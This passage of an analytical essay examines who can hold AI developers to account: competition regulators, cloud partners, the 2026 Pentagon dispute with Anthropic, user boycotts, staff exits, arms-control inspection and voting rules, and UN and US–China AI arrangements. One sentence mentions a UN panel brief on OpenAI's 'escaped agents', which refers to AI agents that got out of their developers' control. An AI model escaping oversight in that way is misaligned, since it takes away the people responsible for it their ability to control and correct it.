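Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers amounted to mergers. It began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after Altman's return. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In September 2024 it had dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because the deal fell below the legal size thresholds, and that November it found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

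The CMA's finding on Microsoft fits the events of 2023, when Microsoft could not stop the board from dismissing Altman but could make it impossible for the board to keep him out.

### Partners as overseers

Cloud companies have advantages over ordinary shareholders. Their engineers work with a developer's models, sometimes before release. They can also change their arrangements with a developer in a weekend, whereas the FTC took almost a year to report on the partnerships and the CMA took 15 months to decide on Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee in 2022, which shows that a partner can take part in decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

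That committee is also the best evidence for caution about relying on a partner for oversight. Hagey reports that Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell his board. A partner that wants the product has an incentive to treat a safety review as a delay. Nadella offered Altman a job in November 2023, before anyone outside OpenAI had examined the directors' complaints. He reassured customers who had built products on OpenAI's models, as he needed to.

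Commercial interest and public safety sometimes overlap. A cloud company that resells a model to banks and hospitals will lose customers if the model leaks their data, and it can probably get such a fault fixed faster than any regulator could. Commercial interest and public safety overlap less when the harm falls on people who buy nothing from the cloud company or the model's developer. They may not overlap at all if a model could give its holders a decisive advantage, because an investor with a large stake and a licence would expect to share in the gains.

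If Google urged Anthropic to delay a model, Anthropic would wonder whether Google was worried about safety or about losing Gemini sales to a competitor. Amazon has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells computing to both. It has less reason than most to care which of them wins, which might make it a fairer judge, but it earns more when they compete harder.

Outsiders can hardly check how the partners use their influence. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two largest computing deals, Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, appear in the suppliers' filings only within larger totals. The FTC could compel the companies to hand over their contracts, but confidentiality limited what its staff could publish, so readers learned what kinds of rights the investors had but few of the actual terms.

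Competition law also discourages partners from becoming better overseers. A right to block dangerous training runs would make Amazon or Google more useful as a check on Anthropic, but it would strengthen the case that the investor had material influence and that regulators should treat the partnership as a merger. Regulators have good reason to worry, since a cloud company that could stop its partner's training runs for safety could also stop them for profit. Independent evaluators could hold such a right without that conflict, but they have no computing to withhold or money to offer as leverage.

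## Customers and staff who leave: the Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott

OpenAI's staff and its main supplier had power over its board in 2023 because they could leave. In 2026 customers tried to influence both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic in February over what the armed forces could do with its Claude models. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users left in protest.

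### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than the public's and allowed activities such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit or see what the Pentagon typed into the model. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years. It cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. These undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

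In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
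| 9 January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any commercial dealings with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, under two separate laws |
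| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the measures challenged in California |
| 8 April | The D.C. appeals court declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

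A supply chain risk is a supplier that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and the government had normally reserved the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. He was proposing to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum had justified the designation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

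### Two courts, two answers

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The law Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon in public. By then, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

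The D.C. judges applied a 2018 procurement law that covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation required no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will always need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

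Katsas's reasoning would cover every company that trains its own models, since all of them shape how their models behave. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. The majority's finding on motive is also hard to reconcile with Michael's statement in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic became hostile "through the press".

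Both rulings were still in force in late November. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a permanent injunction blocks the designation Lin struck down, while the Pentagon may use the other designation to remove Anthropic from its contracts. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported the government's argument that the case raises no broad legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

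### A customer that could not quite leave

The government kept using Anthropic's models while calling the company a risk. The Pentagon used them in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA was beginning to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, summarising a *New York Times* report from May, explains why. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos ran on older ones. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved the arrangement. The draft contract barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use", and the White House wanted to use it as a template for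 other suppliers. If the final contract kept those terms, the NSA agreed to much of what the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for requesting.

The NSA's access was not secure either. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House, rather than Anthropic, had cut off some of the agency from a newer version of the model.

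### Customer or sovereign

Losing a customer is a form of market accountability. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If Hegseth had accepted, this would have been an ordinary case of a large, dissatisfied customer leaving.

Hegseth's order to contractors went much further. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer have used Claude to write its advertisements. An ordinary customer who stops buying cannot forbid others to buy. Lin called the order a secondary boycott, found that Hegseth had no legal authority for it, and classed the measures as a use of "sovereign power, not contractual power". By Grant and Keohane's test the order was coercion, since nobody had given Hegseth the right to impose that penalty. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was coercive in a different way, because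 using the Act would have stopped Anthropic from leaving.

The Pentagon acted as a departing customer but also used coercion, much of which the courts have since removed. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, which is closer to a customer's decision. The designation's label still suggests sabotage.

Hegseth's best argument was that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse a supplier's conditions and buy elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to cut the supplier off from every other military supplier, especially when voters can see so little of how the military uses AI.

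The coercion worried Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred businesses told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's injunction came within a month, so nobody knows how accurate that estimate was. Anthropic still listed its shares in November. The next day Michael repeated on television that it was a supply chain risk. The shares were falling when he spoke, but they had already dropped from a peak of $115.10 to $97.17 on the first day.

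### The ChatGPT boycott

A campaign called QuitGPT was already asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in early February, partly because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February brought the campaign far more attention. Within days the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, and later claimed more. Their count included people who had only signed up on the website or shared the message, so it overstates the number who stopped paying.

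Independent estimates show a sharp reaction. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before. New downloads fell 13 per cent that day and 5 per cent the next. Downloads of Claude rose 37 per cent on 27 February and another 51 per cent on 28 February, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

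These are daily changes in one country, and the uninstall figure does not reveal how many people left or how many came back. OpenAI's own totals hardly moved. It reported 900 million weekly users just before the boycott and more than 900 million at the end of March, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Suppose that all 1.5 million participants had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription. The loss would have been

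1.5 million × $20 = $30 million a month

or about 1.5 per cent of revenue. The participants would have been one in every 600 users. Investors were not put off, since OpenAI completed its huge funding round that same month.

OpenAI quickly changed the contract. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. He said the agreement would now bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, could not use the service without a further contract change. The Pentagon could still use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, subject to OpenAI's stated limits. Because the ban covers only intentional surveillance, it may not stop analysts from collecting Americans' data while looking for something else.

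It is hard to say how much of this the boycott achieved, because legal experts, Anthropic and OpenAI's staff were also criticising the agreement. The spike in uninstalls probably mattered more as publicity than as lost revenue, which was too small to force a change. Users could not check the result, since they could read only the parts of the contract that OpenAI chose to publish.

### What staff obtained

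Staff were fewer than customers but sometimes achieved more. For example, Brockman dropped his second donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected. They had made a specific request that he could grant alone, without changing the company's products or plans, and they did not have to resign to get it.

Resignations visibly changed less. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, left in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. The Pentagon agreement continued. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew attention to his warnings about extinction, but the company kept training models.

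Some employees criticised the government instead of their employers. In March, people from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. case supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic and cited a brief from 38 people who worked in AI when she found that the government's measures discouraged open debate about the technology's dangers.

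The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerned the speed at which companies develop AI, which is much harder to concede. Employees can reasonably ask a single company to drop a donation, but a company that slows down gives ground to competitors whose staff may not have signed. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access, but the summer's security incidents had also put pressure on the company, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

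### Whether leaving weakened the critics inside

Hirschman warned that an institution gets worse when its most demanding members leave first. The Pentagon also lost a demanding supplier, Anthropic, although Hegseth pushed it out. At the February meeting, he said he had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The remaining suppliers were less inclined to object, and they had seen what happened to Anthropic when it did. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

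The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Kalinowski could no longer argue inside the company, but enough critics remained to stop Brockman's donation months later. Being able to leave easily may even have given those who stayed more influence, as Hirschman also predicted, since AI researchers have plenty of other offers and are expensive to replace.

The most worried users were probably the first to delete ChatGPT, leaving OpenAI with users who were less likely to complain. But individual users gave up little influence by leaving, because subscribers have no vote and no meeting to attend. A cancelled subscription is one of the few objections a company is sure to count.

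Many of the users who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had refused the two military uses they objected to, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their exit therefore rewarded a company with stricter terms on those uses. It changed little on other risks, because Anthropic is also racing to build more capable models. Someone who switched because they feared losing control of advanced AI would still be paying a company that develops it.

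### Who cannot leave

Businesses find it harder to switch than individuals do. A person can change phone apps in a minute, but trade associations told Lin that contractors might have to re-engineer products that had Claude built in. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that companies using Claude for federal work now face legal exposure and disruption. Such customers may complain to an AI supplier for a long time before they leave.

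Few companies sell the most capable models, and some own stakes in others. A customer who moves from Google's Gemini to Claude still helps Google, which owns part of Anthropic. The NSA had even less choice because so few models would run on its chips. A buyer with only one workable supplier can hardly threaten to leave. A developer that no longer needed paying customers could ignore such threats altogether.

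The people with most at stake in the Pentagon dispute included Americans whose data the government might use Claude to analyse and people abroad whom an autonomous weapon using it might kill. They were not customers, so they had no subscription to cancel, and most would never learn which company's model the military had used.

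## Inspectors and vetoes: North Korea, chemical weapons and the UN's AI bodies

American AI systems may harm people abroad who cannot vote in American elections and have no subscription to cancel, but those people's governments can act for them through treaties. Punishing a state that breaks a treaty usually takes a vote, and the voting rules largely determine which states can be punished.

Nuclear inspection is the best-developed example of treaty oversight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those other members do not use nuclear material for weapons. The treaty does not require the five powers to accept inspections, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.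 An AI treaty on the same pattern would require inspections of countries without advanced AI but not of the present holders.

### How a finding becomes a penalty

Nuclear inspection is mostly accounting. A state declares how much material it has, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal stores and install cameras to keep track between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans these visits around estimates of how much material a state would need for a bomb and how quickly it could turn that material into one.

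| Material | Amount that matters | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Inspectors would find it harder to set such goals for AI. Suppose a treaty banned training runs that would keep 100,000 chips busy for 90 days. A holder with 300,000 chips could finish in 30 days if the work divided evenly, so the run could start and end between quarterly visits. The finished model would fit on a few hard drives, leaving no stockpile to weigh.

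If nuclear inspectors find something wrong, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors, which decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting for or against. The Board can declare a state in non-compliance, withhold the agency's technical help and recommend suspending the state's membership rights. For anything harsher, it must report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can order every UN member to impose sanctions. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, can veto it.

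### North Korea, 1993 to 2024

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors start work until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it might be hiding more. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that looked like nuclear waste stores, and samples from them could have shown whether it was.

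On 9 February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military, and on 12 March gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, just over seven weeks after Blix's request, the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against.

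The Council was much less decisive. In May it called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In June 1994 the Board cut off most technical help, and North Korea left the agency.

Bargaining achieved more. In October 1994 North Korea promised the United States to freeze its plutonium production under the agency's monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993. The Board referred North Korea to the Council again in February,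 and the Council again imposed nothing.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, thirteen years and eight months after Blix's request. Five days later the Council voted unanimously for broad sanctions. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports, but the country had by then carried out six nuclear tests. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

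In Hirschman's account of exit, customers punish a firm by leaving it. North Korea, the party being held to account, used its right to leave the treaty to escape its overseers. Its withdrawal also weakened the standard by which others could judge it, although later Security Council resolutions set a new one.

In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches of the sanctions, whose mandate it had to renew each year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel, which closed a month later, had been investigating reports that Russia was obtaining North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

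A veto blocks new Council decisions, so Russia could use one to close the panel, whose one-year mandate needed renewal, but not to end the sanctions, which have no expiry date. Expiry dates gave Parliament power over the East India Company and Congress power over telephone surveillance because the institution under scrutiny needed the renewal. In this case the investigators needed it, and one of the countries they were investigating had a veto.

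Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team later that year. It published its first report in May 2025, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and North Korea can dismiss it as a group of their opponents.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The bombing led to the inspectors losing their access. The agency withdrew them for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). By Grant and Keohane's test, the bombing was coercion,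 since no body with a recognised right to punish Iran had ordered it.

The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

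The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had foreseen this problem. A participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could start a thirty-day countdown, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A year after that, Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the committee responsible for the sanctions was not functioning. The procedure stopped a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them.

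In November 2026 the agency still had no information about Iran's declared nuclear material and no access to it, apart from the Bushehr power station. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

or more than ten times the 25 kg in the agency's table. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had lost continuous track of Iran's stocks for about eighteen months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, only that the agency can't tell.

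Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 ends for good. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the IAEA could not demand such visits unless it also condemned the strikes, according to UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites*. Iran has an interest in hiding what survived, but it was also bombed the day after a finding against it, so it has reason to fear telling inspectors where its remaining uranium is.

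### Consensus and majority votes

The Security Council gives a veto to five states. Under a consensus rule, every member has one.

The Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, needs consensus even to agree on its programme of work. In May 2009 it agreed to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan, which feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks, then blocked the arrangements for the talks, which never began. The conference has not completed a treaty since the 1990s.

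The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapon but provides no inspectors. Its members spent more than six years drafting an inspection agreement. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. The members worked by consensus, so the negotiation stopped. AI developers could make the same argument against inspections of their training methods.

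The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and its member states can vote. For two years a joint team from the UN and the OPCW identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, until Russia used its veto in late 2017 to end the team's mandate. After that the OPCW's inspectors could report that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it.

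Britain called a special meeting of members of the Chemical Weapons Convention in June 2018, three months after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. The members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of those voting, which in this case meant 71 votes. Russia was one of the 24 and had no veto.

In April 2020 the OPCW's new team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks. Majority voting at the OPCW had made a public finding possible, but mandatory sanctions still needed the approval of the Security Council, where Russia was protecting Syria with its veto.

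| Body | What a decision needs | Who can block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | A majority of those voting | Half of those voting | Iran reported to the Council, 2026 |
| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member | End of the North Korea panel, 2024 |
| Conference on Disarmament | No objection | Any member | No talks on weapons material since 2009 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No objection, by custom | Any member | End of the inspection talks, 2001 |
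| Chemical weapons conference | Two-thirds of those voting | Just over a third | Power to name culprits, 2018 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains an even stronger rule. Any single member state can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No state has requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

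Part of the explanation may be that a government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, a diplomatic quarrel and a demand to inspect its own laboratories in return. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, points out that sanctions often hurt the overseers who impose them, which limits how often they are used. Similar risks would probably discourage the United States and China from inspecting each other's AI developers, even if a treaty let them.

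### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review how well they are keeping the treaty, and they must all agree on the final document. The conference that opened in New York on 27 April 2026 ended on 22 May without one, the third in a row to do so. Members last adopted a document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

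Negotiators had tried to save the text by removing contested language. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the last version no longer included references to Iran's "non-compliance", concern about North Korea's weapons, or a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals. Their previous agreement, New START, had expired in February. The draft still said that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, but the statement was in brackets because it was still disputed.

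Accounts differ on why the 11th NPT Review Conference failed to reach agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and compares it with the regional disputes that prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press blames differences over nuclear disarmament. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say which of the 191 parties had blocked agreement.

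A Security Council veto is at least public, and since 2022 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, has held a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto. Russia had to defend its 2024 veto there. A conference that decides by consensus, however, can fail without any government having to explain itself.

The failure did not end the treaty, and the agency can go on inspecting because its Board doesn't need consensus. The conference could not have fined or sanctioned anyone. But the members were left without an agreed statement of who was breaking the treaty, which overseers could have cited later.

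### The UN and Europe on AI

No international body has even the limited power over AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency has over nuclear material. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in a single resolution, adopted without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, at most two from any one country, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. Their main task is to write an annual report that summarises existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role.

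The panel has no right to question a company, read its records or enter a laboratory, so it could not compel anyone to give evidence for its September 2026 brief on OpenAI's escaped agents. The brief may still matter, because governments that distrust American companies have reason to trust forty scientists from many countries more than they trust an American agency.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs summarise the discussion, and participants do not negotiate a binding text.

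The United States could not stop the Assembly's other members from creating the panel or choosing its scientists, but an Assembly majority cannot oblige an American company to hand over a test result. It was easy to outvote the United States, where most holders of advanced AI operate, because the resolution required so little of it.

Stronger proposals have made little progress. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) recalls that when governments discussed global AI institutions at a UN summit in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He also cites a UN estimate from that year that only the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none. Most existing rules are voluntary.

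The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. Non-European countries can also join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Signing commits a state to little until it ratifies, and the convention needs five ratifications to take effect.

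States that join the convention must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, they may apply the convention's rules or choose other suitable measures. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Those exceptions cover much of what an overseer of advanced AI would want to see. Members report to one another on what they have done, and each must have an independent domestic supervisor, but the convention does not provide for international inspectors or fines.

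### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have the most leverage over each other, since both can restrict trade and both are developing advanced AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

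The best-known result was an understanding, which Bessent described on CNBC, that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both leaders had agreed to this, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

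Bessent's statements leave the commitment unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. If a commander ordered an offensive and sent drones that pick their own targets, the order would satisfy the second version, because a person started the operation. It would break the first, which would also require a person to take part in choosing the targets.

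An earlier understanding was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither promise provides for inspection, but other governments can quote the published accounts if one side breaks the agreement.

| Body or agreement | What it may inspect | What it may impose | How states decided |
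|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nothing; it reviews existing research | Nothing; it can only publish | Created without a vote; members approved 117–2 |
| Global Dialogue | Nothing | Nothing | Created without a vote |
| Council of Europe convention | Members' reports on themselves | No fines or sanctions | Ministers of member states adopted it |
| US–China dialogue | What each side chooses to share | Nothing jointly; each keeps its trade restrictions | Two leaders agreed |

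The United States used one of those restrictions three days before the summit, when it tightened limits on Chinese firms' access to advanced American chips, including chips they rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports analysts' view that Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own. In Grant and Keohane's terms this is bargaining rather than accountability, because the United States was protecting its lead and had not found that China had broken an agreed rule. The chip limits may slow a Chinese programme more than any inspector could, but they also give China a reason to make its own chips and depend less on the United States.

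### If the holder were an international body

Some researchers want governments to build the most capable AI together, so that no single country or company controls it. The joint project would itself need overseers, most obviously its member states, whose influence would depend on how they divided the votes.

One state, one vote gives everybody a voice but fits world politics badly. Keohane notes that giving China and Cameroon equal votes would violate the equality of individuals that democrats value. The countries paying for the project would also have to let others outvote them.

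The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives countries votes roughly in proportion to the money they subscribe. It decides most matters by a simple majority of those votes, but a change in the subscriptions needs 85 per cent. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so if every other country votes yes, they reach only

100% − 16.5% = 83.5%

In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to double total subscriptions and give more weight to large developing economies. The change needed American approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015. Legislators accountable only to American voters had delayed a decision of 188 countries for five years.

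If the largest member has a share *a* of the votes and a decision needs a share *q*, that member can block the decision when *a* is greater than 1 − *q* and pass it alone when *a* is at least *q*. The United States can block the Fund's largest decisions but cannot pass them alone.

In 2025 Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence. The United States and a group of mainly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide communications satellite system. Comsat, an American company, managed the system and at first had about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions also needed at least another 12.5 per cent from other members. Hadshar and MacAskill see this as a way to give allies a real say while leaving the United States enough control to want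 to join. Intelsat's members also started under temporary terms and renegotiated them later, with a smaller American share, so they did not have to settle every question before launching a satellite.

Suppose Comsat had been training AI models and had abused its position. The other members, with 39 per cent of the votes, could not have passed a penalty. But if each training run had needed advance approval by 73.5 per cent of the votes, Comsat could not have started one without their help. A high voting threshold protects a dominant member from punishment, but it also stops that member from acting alone if every action needs prior approval. A joint AI project would therefore be safer if its authority to train models lapsed at short intervals and members had to vote to renew it.

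Voting rules would not stop the host country's government from sending soldiers into the data centre and taking the models. Members could each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that nobody could unlock a stored model without several of them. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the building might copy it then. Keohane gives an extreme example of overseers with formal rights and no power. Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but one of its members who demanded an account from him "would have had a short life expectancy".

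People outside the member governments would have even fewer remedies. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because a 1946 convention gives the UN immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 and proposed a $400 million fund for Haiti but raised only a small part of it. If a joint AI project with the same immunity caused a disaster, no court would hear the victims' case.

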